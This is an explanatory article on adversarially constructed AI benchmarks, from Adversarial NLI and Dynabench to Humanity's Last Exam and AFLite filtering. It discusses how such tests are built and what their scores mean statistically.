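# Adversarially constructed benchmarks: how tests are built from examples that models get wrong, and what their scores mean

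## What a benchmark score measures, and why some tests are made hard on purpose

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with reference answers and a scoring rule, which researchers use to measure or compare AI models. GSM8K, a typical benchmark, consists of grade-school math word problems, and a model earns a point for each answer that matches the reference answer. Benchmark builders commonly write the items themselves, borrow them from older benchmarks or take them from human exams. An adversarial benchmark is made of items that people wrote, kept or edited because some model had answered them wrongly. This makes the test hard on purpose, so low scores are partly a result of how it was built.

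Because these tests are built from examples that models get wrong, their scores are easy to misread. If a model answers 40% of the items correctly, we can't tell from that score whether it fails one time in a hundred in ordinary use or one time in three.

### A score as an estimate

Buyers want to know how a model will do on inputs similar to a benchmark's questions, not just on the questions themselves. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore treats the questions as random draws from a large, unseen population of questions. Accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right, then estimates the model's average score over that population. If a model has accuracy p on n independent questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of p.

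*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. NIST's *New Report* on the work describes *benchmark accuracy* as performance on the fixed questions in the set and *generalized accuracy* as performance across the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because estimates of generalized accuracy include the extra uncertainty about which questions were chosen for the set.

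All of this holds only for the population from which the items are a fair sample, and often nobody can say what that population is. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 17.1% used random sampling for at least some of their items. Another 12.3% used only datasets that were easy to get, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. One of its examples is AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how well it does with larger numbers.

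The population users care about is usually the natural distribution, the mix of inputs a system receives in ordinary use, in the proportions in which they occur. For a program that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, this is the reviews people actually post, most of them blunt and a few ironic. Researchers cannot always sample from it. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) points out that for tasks that pair a passage with a question, there is often no natural source that isolates the skill being tested. When people do type real questions into a product, they ask what they already believe it can handle. The natural distribution therefore depends on the system and changes as users learn what it can do.

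### What a random sample leaves out

Suppose the film-review classifier has learned from ordinary reviews that "bad" and "boring" go with a negative verdict and "superb" with a positive one. It is right on typical reviews, because someone who hated a film tends to say so several times. But when a reviewer writes "not bad at all", the classifier labels the review negative.

Suppose also that the classifier gets 1% of all reviews wrong. A random sample of 1,000 will contain about 10 of these mistakes. By Miller's formula the standard error is 0.31 percentage points, so a sample with exactly 10 failures puts the error rate between about 0.4% and 1.6%. That is quite a good estimate of everyday error, but 10 failures are close to useless for studying what goes wrong. Three might involve negation and two might involve irony, and three cases are too few to show whether the classifier mishandles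 negation in general. Collecting 500 failures this way would mean labeling about 50,000 reviews.

Imagine all possible reviews arranged so that similar wordings are close together. The classifier's decision boundary is the line where its answer changes from one label to the other, and the correct boundary is the line where the *right* answer changes. "Bad" and "not bad at all" are close together on opposite sides of the correct boundary, but the classifier's boundary runs elsewhere and leaves both on the negative side. Most reviews are much farther from the correct boundary. When Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, turned a negative IMDb review into a positive one, they changed its wording in at least four places. A crude boundary and the correct one give the same answers for such reviews, and failures are scarce because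 a random sample consists mostly of them.

A second problem, which Gardner and colleagues describe, is that builders usually split one pool of data into training and test sets, so both have the same gaps. SNLI, for example, is a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model must judge whether one sentence follows from the other. The words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in pairs where one does follow. A model can learn this accidental pattern in training and use it to score better on the test.

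Real film reviews show the same pattern as the invented ones, though less starkly. Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco (2022), in *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora*, found a negation in 16% of the sentences in SST-2, a standard collection drawn from film reviews. They read 263 such sentences from the part reserved for validation. In 63% of these, deleting the negation would not have changed the correct label. RoBERTa, a leading language model of the period, scored 0.94 on sentences without negation and 0.93 on sentences with it (the measure is F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1). It scored 0.86 on the sentences where the negation decided the answer. Someone who only compared sentences with and without negation would have seen a drop of 0.01 and could easily have missed this weakness.

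### When the best models all score near the top

Scarce failures also make it hard to compare good models. If a second film-review classifier has an error rate of 0.8% instead of 1%, its expected number of failures on 1,000 random reviews is 8, compared with 10 for the first. If each classifier gets its own random sample, the standard error of the difference in error rates is about 0.42 percentage points, twice the difference. Miller shows that testing both on the same reviews usually narrows the uncertainty, but a difference of two failures is still weak evidence for ranking them.

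Bowman and Dahl note that an improvement from 98% to 98.1% removes the same fraction of a model's errors as one from 80% to 81%. They say that detecting the smaller gain takes two orders of magnitude more test data. By the simple formula for sample size, it still requires about twelve times as much labelled data; the factor is smaller because scores near 100% also vary less.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high on it that it no longer separates them. The creators of GLUE, a suite of language tasks from 2018, judged that solving it was "beyond the capability of current transfer learning methods", but *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) reports that GLUE saturated within a year. According to Bowman and Dahl, the organisers of its successor, SuperGLUE, asked researchers to propose tasks but had to leave most of the proposals off the leaderboard because an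 existing model already matched or beat the majority vote of human crowd workers on them.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tried to measure how common saturation is. Their index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the first and fifth models' scores divided by the standard error of that gap. It equals 1 when the top five models are tied. Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more, which corresponds to a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors. To keep very large test sets from dominating, they replaced the number of items with its square root when computing the standard error, so a test with 1,000 items counts as if it had about 32. When they used the full number, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same band of the index. Their ranking of benchmarks by saturation therefore looks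 fairly reliable, but the count of 29 does not. The index also reflects only how close together the top models are, not how high they score. When the top models are close together at a low score, Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and a new kind of model may end it.

The problem persists with the stronger models of 2026. The co-chairs of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) call the leading models "nearly indistinguishable from one another". In October the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its composite index of model capability and, among other changes, removed saturated questions from its own knowledge test. If every leading model passes a valid test of some skill, the simplest interpretation is that they all have the skill, but the test no longer helps people choose between them.

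### Two aims, and a third that hard tests do not serve

People make tests hard on purpose to find enough failures to study and to tell strong models apart without labelling a hundred thousand items.

Kiela and colleagues defend the search for failures by saying that once a system does critical work, its worst case is much more interesting than its average case. Rare failures also add up. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 current models 544 prompts that people find easy. The best five got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to succeed on every repeated attempt and every close variant of a prompt. Much of that drop may be compounding, since four independent answers, each with a 97% chance of being correct, are all correct only 89% of the time. That compounding matters to a business that runs the same task thousands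 of times a day.

A hard test is the wrong tool for estimating how often a model makes mistakes in everyday use. Bowman and Dahl observe that, for any model that makes errors, someone could build a benchmark entirely from those errors. If the film-review classifier's ten misses were made into a test, the classifier would score 0% on it while still being right on 99% of the reviews people post. Bowman and Dahl also argue that collecting current models' failures is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark, and they would prefer conventional test sets that are larger, harder and more carefully checked. Their objection seems right when such scores are read as a measure of ability, but it doesn't apply to looking for failures in order to understand them, and they would keep a place for periodic contests in which people try to break several systems.

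### Early searches for errors

*Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) describes a firm that screens web pages for hate speech to keep advertisers' brands away from it. Suppose one page in a thousand contains hate speech, and the classifier is right on 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones. Among 20,000 random pages, 20 are hateful, and the classifier misses one of them while raising about 1,000 false alarms. A checker would have to read 20,000 pages to find one serious error, a hateful page that the classifier missed. Checking the pages on which the classifier is unsure finds errors faster, but only where its owners already expect them. Attenberg and colleagues wanted to find the errors it makes with confidence, which they called "unknown unknowns".

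The researchers paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small jobs, to find web pages that the classifier would get wrong. Workers submitted addresses and earned up to 50 cents when trusted judges agreed that the classifier was wrong. At first, workers had to wait minutes or hours for the judges' decision, so the researchers changed the system to show the classifier's output at once. Even with that feedback, workers sent in harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, which were easy to find, and some submitted random addresses and insisted that the classifier was wrong. The researchers then set a separate task for each type of error and tied the bonus to the classifier's confidence. For hate speech, 27% of the submitted pages exposed an error, compared with 9% of pages in a sample spread evenly over the classifier's confidence levels. For adult content, the figures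 were just over 25% and 16%. In a quarter of the errors the workers found, the classifier had labeled the page harmless with complete confidence.

These percentages describe only the examples submitted by people paid to look for errors, so they don't measure how often the classifier fails on the web at large. In a follow-up, a new model trained on the workers' examples learned to classify them fairly well, so they were not scattered oddities. It did poorly on the errors from the ordinary sample, which were mostly close to the original classifier's decision boundary. The phrase "Not bad at all" could easily be a confident error, because it is close to the correct boundary but deep inside the region that the classifier labels negative.

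Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, made hard test items by adding a distracting sentence to the end of each paragraph in SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. If the question was which city Tesla moved to in 1880, the added sentence might be about a man called Tadakatsu moving to Chicago in 1881. A program changed the key words of the question, supplied a false answer of the same type as the right one and turned the result into a statement. Crowd workers then corrected the grammar and rejected sentences that contradicted the right answer.

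Adding a sentence to each SQuAD paragraph lowered the average F1 of sixteen published models from 75.4% to 36.4%. This drop somewhat overstates the contrast with human readers, because the procedure tried up to five sentences per item and kept the one that lowered the model's score most. With one approved sentence picked at random, the models still averaged only about 47%, a loss of some 29 points, while human readers lost 3.4 points. The models were matching words between the question and the paragraph, which works on most of SQuAD.

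Deliberately hard tests of this sort differ from computed perturbations, in which a program adds faint noise to an image's pixels or swaps characters in a text ("foolish" becomes "fo01ish") until a model's answer changes, even though the right answer stays the same. In text, such programs also tend to produce flawed examples. Wang, Xu and colleagues found in *Adversarial GLUE* that around 90% of the automatically generated examples either changed the meaning of the text or misled human annotators as well.

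Since then, builders of hard tests have relied on three methods. They write new items and try them against a live model, as on the Dynabench platform, filter an existing pool of items, which is called adversarial filtering, or edit existing items to make contrast sets.

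## People writing examples against a live model

The workers in *Beat the Machine* searched for existing web pages. By 2019 several research groups were instead asking people to write hard examples while a model answered each attempt immediately. Researchers call the model an in-the-loop model because its answers determine which examples enter the test. A fooling example is one that the in-the-loop model gets wrong and whose reference answer other people confirm.

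### From a passage to a confirmed error

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) used a procedure that later projects built on. Its task was natural language inference, as in SNLI. Given a passage and a statement, a model classifies the statement as definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither.

The writer, a worker on Mechanical Turk, receives a passage and a target label. One passage was a news item about a goose that ran onto a rugby field during a game while the crowd chanted its name. The target label was "definitely correct", so the writer needed a true statement that the model would mislabel. The writer wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name, and the model chose "neither".

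Writers immediately see the model's answer and the probability it gives each label. If the model is right, they try another statement for the same passage and label, using the probabilities to judge whether they are getting closer. Nie and colleagues allowed five tries in the first round and ten in later rounds. When the model gets one wrong, the writer explains why. The goose writer pointed out that people who chant a name must think they know it, and guessed that the word "believed" had caused the mistake.

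At this point either the model or the writer could be wrong, so two other people check the label. If both agree with the writer, the example counts as a model error. If they disagree with each other, a third person breaks the tie. This happened with "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat", a statement written to contradict a passage about melee weapons. One checker thought the passage left the question open, but the other two sided with the writer. Writers earned a bonus only for errors that the checkers confirmed, so they gained little by mislabelling a statement on purpose.

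At the end of a round, the researchers train a new model on the collected examples and on older data. The training set also includes attempts that the old model answered correctly, but the test set contains only confirmed examples that fooled it. Some test examples come from writers whose work is not in the training set, which makes it possible to check whether a model has merely learned particular writers' habits. People then write examples against the new model, using new passages.

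### Three rounds of Adversarial NLI

Nie and colleagues ran three rounds of example writing against two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa. In the second and third rounds, they trained several copies of RoBERTa from different random starting points and picked one at random for each attempt, so that writers could not exploit the quirks of a single copy.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
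| In-the-loop model | BERT-Large | RoBERTa, several copies | RoBERTa, several copies, with round 2 added to the training data |
| Source of passages | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, transcripts, how-to guides and others |
| Training examples | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Validation and test examples | 1,000 each | 1,000 each | 1,200 each |
| Model disagreed with writer | 29.68% | 16.59% | 17.47% |
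| Confirmed model errors | 18.33% | 8.07% | 8.60% |
| Average tries per passage | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Average time per confirmed example | 199 seconds | 355 seconds | 284 seconds |

The share of attempts that produced a confirmed error fell from nearly one in five in the first round to fewer than one in ten in the second. Retraining may not be the only cause, because several other things changed between the rounds. RoBERTa was already a stronger model than BERT, and it had an extra dataset to learn from. The higher limit on tries may also have lowered the rate, because a writer stuck on a difficult passage could now add ten correct model answers to the total instead of five.

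The third round shows how much the error rate depends on the material. The model had more training data than before, but new kinds of passage made the writers' job easier, and the rate rose slightly, from 8.07% to 8.60%. On Wikipedia passages alone, it fell to 6.92%, and writers needed 7.4 tries on average.

The two error rates in the table also differ by a lot. Checkers confirmed 62% of the model's disagreements with the writer in the first round, but only about half in the second and third. As real model errors become rarer, doubtful labels make up a larger share of the apparent failures, which is one way that wrong answer keys get into hard tests.

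Nie and colleagues were impressed by the progress over three rounds, but noted that untrained workers could still fool the best models without much trouble. The workers took about five minutes on average to find each confirmed error.

### Same instructions, three different opponents

In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) collected three sets of reading-comprehension questions, now known together as AdversarialQA, changing only the model that the question writers tried to fool. The weakest model was BiDAF, an older type of neural network from 2017. The other two were BERT and RoBERTa. All three were trained on SQuAD.

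A worker reads a Wikipedia paragraph, writes a question about it and highlights the answer. The model then picks out its own answer. Because two people can reasonably highlight slightly different stretches of text, the researchers measured the overlap between the two answers with F1, which here is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both answers. They counted the model's answer as correct if its F1 was above 40%.

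If the worker highlights "New York" and the model answers "New York City", the overlap is 2 × 2 / (2 + 3), or 80%, and the model wins. A larger difference in length lowers the overlap. If the right answer is one word and the model returns a five-word phrase containing it, the overlap is only 33%, and the model loses even though a human reader might accept the phrase.

Workers received $2 per task for writing up to five questions that the model answered incorrectly. Bartolo and colleagues trained and tested the workers first, then kept inspecting samples of their work and threw out everything from anyone whose success rate in these checks fell below 80%. Three other people tried each validation and test question, and the researchers dropped the question if none gave an answer matching the writer's. This inevitably removed some questions that were valid but hard.

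| | BiDAF | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's F1 on ordinary SQuAD questions | 77.5% | 90.3% | 93.6% |
| Attempts that beat the model | 59.4% | 47.1% | 44.0% |
| Average time per task | 552 seconds | 722 seconds | 686 seconds |
| Questions that another person could answer | 88.0% | 85.4% | 82.6% |
| Human F1 on the test questions | 78.5% | 76.9% | 73.7% |

If workers wrote all five questions in every task, each question took about 110 seconds against BiDAF, 144 against BERT and 137 against RoBERTa. Excluding questions that nobody else could answer raises these times to roughly 125, 169 and 166 seconds per valid question. The time per valid question rose by about a third from BiDAF to BERT and then levelled off, although RoBERTa was stronger than BERT on SQuAD.

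In the first two rows of the table, going from BiDAF to RoBERTa closed 72% of the gap to a perfect SQuAD score but reduced the share of attempts that beat the model by only 26%. The progress on SQuAD was real, but much of it disappeared when the people asking questions were trying to make the model fail.

Questions that stronger models got wrong were also harder for people, as the last two rows show. Some of this is real difficulty and some is probably ambiguity, but these figures can't separate the two. The questions also shared less wording with their paragraphs. The longest run of words that a question shares with its paragraph averages 3.0 words in SQuAD and 2.0 in the set written against RoBERTa. The shorter overlap makes it harder to find the answer by matching words, the shortcut that Jia and Liang had exposed. But the workers' screen told them to avoid words from the paragraph, so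 they didn't discover this weakness entirely on their own.

Each of the three sets has 10,000 training questions, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. Unlike Nie and colleagues, Bartolo and colleagues kept only questions the model got wrong, even for training. The project cost about $27,000, or 75 cents a question.

### Dynabench and the validated model error rate

Facebook's AI researchers opened Dynabench, a website for collecting examples in this way, in September 2020. They planned to run new rounds indefinitely, so that a new test would be ready whenever models caught up with the old one. The site showed visitors the model's probabilities and could highlight the words that most influenced its answer.

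Kiela and colleagues started with four tasks. Adversarial NLI supplied the first three rounds for natural language inference, and *Beat the AI* supplied the first round for question answering. The other two tasks were classifying sentences as positive, negative or neutral, and detecting hate speech. They hired and trained analysts for the hate speech task instead of using crowd workers, because judging hate speech takes more care.

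To compare models without a fixed set of questions, the platform used the validated model error rate:

validated model error rate = model errors that people have confirmed ÷ all examples that people submitted

If writers submit 1,000 examples, the model disagrees with them on 400, and checkers agree with the writer on 300 of those, the model's confirmed error rate is 30%. A lower rate means people find the model harder to fool.

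| | Natural language inference | Question answering | Sentiment | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validated model error rate | 33.24% | 33.74% | 35.00% | 43.90% |
| Examples submitted | 170,294 | 36,406 | 19,975 | 41,255 |
| Rounds so far | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Kiela and colleagues concluded from these rates that language processing was "far from solved". They also warned against comparing the tasks, because the models and the writing screens differed. Hate speech has the highest rate, but its examples were written by trained analysts, who may be better than crowd workers at fooling a classifier. Nie and colleagues pointed out that even within one task, the rate tracks a model's quality only if the writers stay equally skilled and the passages equally difficult.

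The 33.24% figure for inference is also hard to reconcile with the earlier data. The three rounds of Adversarial NLI account for 169,265 of the 170,294 examples, and Nie and colleagues reported confirmed errors on 9.52% of them. Even if all 1,029 newer examples had fooled the model, the combined rate would be only about 10%. The 33.24% may describe the newest round alone, but Kiela and colleagues don't explain it. The difference between the two figures is not evidence that models had become easier to fool.

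### Real sentences, prices and objections

People who write sentences purely to trick a model can produce text that nobody would write otherwise. The sentiment project tested a remedy by having some workers write sentences from scratch while others edited a sentence from a real product or service review until the model failed. Kiela and colleagues found that editing worked better. Workers usually made substantial changes, and the results were more varied in their language. An edited sentence also keeps some of the original's subject matter and phrasing, so it is probably closer to what a classifier would process in use, even though someone altered it to cause an error.

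Examples written against a model cost more than ordinary ones. According to the datasets' creators, a validated example cost about $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for its successor, MultiNLI, but closer to $1.00 on average for Adversarial NLI. The extra money pays for failed attempts and for people to check the successful ones. Kiela and colleagues expected the price to rise as models improved, but argued that it could still be worthwhile if the resulting tests lasted longer.

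They also addressed several objections to the method. Writers may concentrate on one weakness, so that the next model corrects it but gets worse at something earlier models could do. They proposed testing every new model on all the earlier rounds and on good conventional tests. A collection might also suit one model too closely, which they hoped to prevent by having people write examples against several different models. They conceded that nobody can write examples against future models, and that the method depends on present models being good enough to stand in for them.

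A changing benchmark makes scores from different years hard to compare. Kiela and colleagues replied that machine-translation researchers already deal with this problem, since their annual contest uses new material each time and nobody treats a score from 2014 as equivalent to one from 2016. That approach works for ranking the systems of a given year, but it is less useful for measuring how much models have improved over five years, unless somebody also runs the new models on the old rounds.

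### What became of the platform

Dynabench grew quickly at first. In *Dynatask*, Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues (2022) counted 24 tasks, 5,595 crowd workers and 559,229 examples, about twice as many examples as a year earlier. They had also replaced the months of programming needed to add a task with a short settings file, in which the organiser chose the type of data, the scoring rule and the test for whether a model was wrong.

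But many of the new users had no interest in fooling models. The organisers of a translation contest covering more than 10,000 language pairs used Dynabench only to receive and score entries. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on relatively small amounts of text, did the same, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025). Both groups wanted a leaderboard that somebody else maintained.

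Facebook later handed Dynabench to MLCommons, an industry consortium known for its tests of computing hardware. MLCommons merged the project with DataPerf, a set of contests about data quality, in a single working group. The group's page, MLCommons' *Data-centric ML*, lists three new tasks a year and a "sustainable funding model" among its goals. The platform continued after its founders left, but it did not become the standard way to test language models.

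One probable reason is that the platform suited tasks with a small set of labels or with answers that a model could copy from a passage. Kiela and colleagues acknowledged that testing free writing would need more research, because it is hard to tell whether a model has been fooled when there is no single right answer. Within a few years, most people were using language models for free writing.

### Experts against frontier models

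Kiela and colleagues also predicted that fooling models would become a job for experts, and that linguists would be essential. The best-known later project, Humanity's Last Exam, did rely on experts, but most of its questions were about mathematics and the sciences. It appeared in January 2025. A year later the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors (2026) published the full account in *Nature* as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Scale AI is a company that supplies data for training and testing models, and the Center for AI Safety is a research nonprofit.

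Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions wrote the questions. One asks how many paired tendons a particular small bone in a hummingbird supports, and another asks for a translation of an inscription on a Roman tombstone. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam. Each question has a short answer or at least five options, which avoids having to judge free writing. Contributors also had to supply a full solution to each question.

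Before a contributor could submit a question, several leading models tried to answer it. A short-answer question went forward only if the models failed. A multiple-choice question went forward if they did worse on average than random guessing. If a model reached the right answer by bad reasoning, the organisers encouraged the contributor to alter the question, for example by changing the number of options. Contributors could revise their questions against live models, much as the Mechanical Turk workers had, but the organisers did not retrain the models or run further rounds.

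The organisers recorded more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 of these, or roughly one in five, produced questions that stumped the models. Reviewers with graduate degrees then gave each question one to three reviews and helped its author improve it. That left about 6,000 candidates. After a second review, the organisers published 2,500 questions, about one for every 28 attempts. They kept others private so they could later check whether a model had merely learned the public ones.

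The $500,000 prize fund paid $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. The prizes alone come to $200 per public question, compared with about $1.00 per example in Adversarial NLI. The $200 excludes the time of contributors who won nothing. Kiela and colleagues were right that the price would rise. In 2019 a crowd worker could fool a model in five minutes, but only a specialist could reliably stump its successors, at least on questions with clear academic answers.

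Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* says that after the launch, the organisers paid people to report errors until March 2025 and removed the errors they could confirm. They also looked for questions that a model could answer with a search engine but not without one, checked these by hand and dropped those whose answers were easy to find online. The set reached its final size of 2,500 questions in April 2025.

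### How long the exam stayed hard

In the *Nature* paper's results for models available at launch, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. DeepSeek R1, which could not process images, scored 8.5% on the text-only questions. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI acknowledge that the scores were low partly by design, since they had rejected questions that models could answer. Models still scored above zero because their answers vary between runs and they sometimes guess correctly, and the organisers chose not to filter out every question that a model might get right this way. They cautioned that small gains near zero are weak evidence of progress.

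The models were also badly overconfident. The researchers asked them how sure they were of each answer, and the typical gap between stated confidence and accuracy was more than 70 percentage points for every model tested at launch. GPT-5, released later in 2025, had a gap of 50 points and scored 25.3%.

An agent with access to outside information had reached a similar score much earlier. In February 2025, weeks after the benchmark's launch, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's deep research had scored 26.6%, about three times the previous best. Deep research could spend up to half an hour on a task and gather information from many sources, whereas the models tested at launch had answered without help. The organisers had also not yet removed the easily searchable questions, although Scale AI says removing them made little difference to the scores of the models it tested.

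At launch the organisers had thought it plausible that a model would pass 50% by the end of 2025. That turned out to be slightly early. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*, the record on February 12, 2026 was 48.4%, held by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. By June, a table compiled by R&D World (2026) from the companies' own documents had two models above 50% without tools and four above it with them:

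| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% |

On these figures, the best score rose from under 10% to over 50% in roughly a year and a half. By comparison, GLUE, which was not built against a live model, saturated within a year. The exam cost far more to make and lasted somewhat longer, though AI was also progressing much faster by then.

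The June scores also show that a test can still separate leading models when it is no longer extremely hard and the best of them get most of it right. With 2,500 questions, a score near 59% has a standard error of about one percentage point. The 2.2-point gap between the two Mythos models without tools could be chance, but the 17.6-point gap between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.5 is too large to be chance.

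It's less clear what each record means, because people often quote scores that aren't comparable. Zoom, the video-call company, started a *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* after finding that other lists excluded tools or mixed results on the full exam with those on the text-only questions. Tools raised the scores of the four models in the June table by 5.5 to 10.8 points, more than the gap between some of the models.

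Web access creates another difficulty because the questions are public and people discuss them online. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a summary of Anthropic's testing of Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the exam. Anthropic also used a second model to check the transcripts for signs that Mythos Preview had looked up an answer, and marked confirmed cases as wrong. These precautions should catch obvious copying, but any list of blocked sites is likely to be incomplete, and neither precaution addresses questions that a model may have seen in training.

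Refusals also make the scores harder to interpret. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes an independent run in which Claude Fable 5 scored 53% and declined to answer 9% of the questions. If the testers counted those refusals as wrong, the model was right on about 58% of the questions it attempted. A user might care about either figure, since the lower one shows how often the product gives a right answer and the higher one is closer to what the model knows.

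By late October 2026, at least one prominent ranking had dropped the exam. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists it among "Legacy Evaluations", and the company's main index uses a test called HLE-Diamond instead. Models have not reached 100% on the exam and may never do so, because some answers in its answer key are wrong. Live Science puts human experts at around 90% on questions in their own fields.

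Some researchers have gone back to asking the public for questions that ordinary people find easy. For Humanity's First Exam, Kelly and colleagues selected starting questions that were simple, relatable and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. When Google DeepMind released the test in November 2026, it also opened a three-week public contest. The contest offered $50,000 in prizes to people who could find tasks that the best models still fail, according to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*.

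## Filtering an existing pool by what models get wrong

Writing questions against a live model is slow, and most attempts fail. Adversarial filtering starts from a pool of existing questions. The builders run one or more models on the whole pool and throw out the questions that the models answer correctly.

### One model or a panel

The simplest rule is to drop every item that a single model gets right. If the film-review classifier with the 1% error rate ran on 50,000 reviews, this rule would leave about 500 genuine mistakes. It would also leave almost every mislabelled review, because the classifier's answer would not match the label. On multiple-choice questions with four options, a model that guesses is right a quarter of the time, so the rule also discards about a quarter of the questions that the model can't answer.

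Lee, Son and colleagues (2026), in *KMMMU*, applied this rule four times. They collected 68,214 questions with images from Korean civil service tests, technical qualification exams, and school and university Olympiads. Each model tried only the questions that the previous ones had got wrong.

| Model | Questions tried | Answered correctly and removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision-Instruct | 68,214 | 18,309 | 27% |
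| InternVL-3.5-38B | 49,905 | 8,390 | 17% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 41,515 | 18,368 | 44% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 23,147 | 19,681 | 85% |

This left 3,466 questions, about 5% of the pool. A question stayed in only if all four models got it wrong, so one lucky guess was enough to remove it. If all four models guess independently at a four-option question, the chance that they all miss it is 0.75⁴, or 32%. The rule would therefore discard about two thirds of the questions that none of the models could answer without guessing.

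Lee and colleagues warn that the filtered set is not a random sample of Korean exam questions. They compared the questions' text before and after filtering and found a similar spread of content, but this comparison can't show whether the questions still require the same mix of skills. They then selected 627 questions that three more models had all missed. The share of questions that depend on Korean laws, institutions or culture rose from 8.7% of the 3,466 to 12.1% of the 627, so the extra filter changed the mix of questions.

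Many builders decide which items to keep by combining the results of several models, called a panel. Lee and colleagues describe how the builders of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the widely used exam-question set MMLU, removed the questions that more than four of eight models solved. If all eight models guess at a four-option question, the chance that five or more get it right is under 3%, so the panel discards far fewer hard questions because of lucky guesses than a single model would. The panel also keeps questions that some of its models can solve, so scores can still differ.

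The cut was uneven across subjects. *MMLU-Pro* (2024) reports that the filter removed 225 of 454 biology questions and more than half of those in business, history and psychology. The builders added new questions from other sources in subjects such as mathematics and physics, but the law, history and philosophy questions all come from the MMLU questions that remained after filtering.

The choice of panel depends on what the builders want to remove. Lee and colleagues note that the panel for MMMU-Pro, a test with images, was four text-only models. The builders removed a question if at least three of them solved it, since a model evidently didn't need the picture. For *ProactiveBench* (2026), the panel had 22 models from ten families, to reduce the test's dependence on any one of them. The choice of panel can still change which model scores highest.

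*AutoCodeBench* (Chou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a much milder rule for programming problems. It dropped a problem only if one mid-level model solved it in all ten attempts, which removed 25.1% of the Python problems. A problem that the model solves 90% of the time would have about a 65% chance of staying in.

### AFLite: removing what simple classifiers can predict

A text-only panel removes a flaw that the builders already know about. AFLite, short for "lightweight adversarial filtering", is meant to remove accidental cues that nobody has identified, such as the words in SNLI that hint at the label. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced the algorithm, and Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, tested it on several datasets. With their settings for SNLI, it works as follows:

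1. Train a language model on a random 10% of the data and set that part aside. Use the trained model to turn each remaining item into a list of numbers that represents it.
2. Pick 50,000 items at random and train a simple linear classifier to predict their labels from these numbers. Then have it predict the labels of all the other items. Do this 64 times, with a new random selection each time.
3. Give each item a predictability score, which is the number of correct predictions divided by all the predictions made while the item was outside the training selection.
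4. Remove the 10,000 items with the highest scores, but only those that score at least 0.75.
5. Go back to step 2 with the items that are left. Stop when fewer than 10,000 items reach the threshold or when the dataset has shrunk to a chosen minimum size.

SNLI has about 550,000 training items, so in the first pass each item is outside the training selection about 58 times out of 64. An item that the classifiers get right in 52 of those 58 times scores 0.90 and is a candidate for removal, while one they get right 35 times scores 0.60 and stays.

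An item's score counts only predictions from classifiers that weren't trained on it, because a classifier could have memorised the labels of its training items. Going back to step 2 also affects how hard the remaining items are. When Le Bras and colleagues used a single model to remove the most predictable items in one pass, RoBERTa scored 72.1% on what was left, compared with 62.6% on a dataset of the same size produced by the full procedure. There are too many possible subsets to check for the least predictable one, so the algorithm removes the most predictable items a slice at a time.

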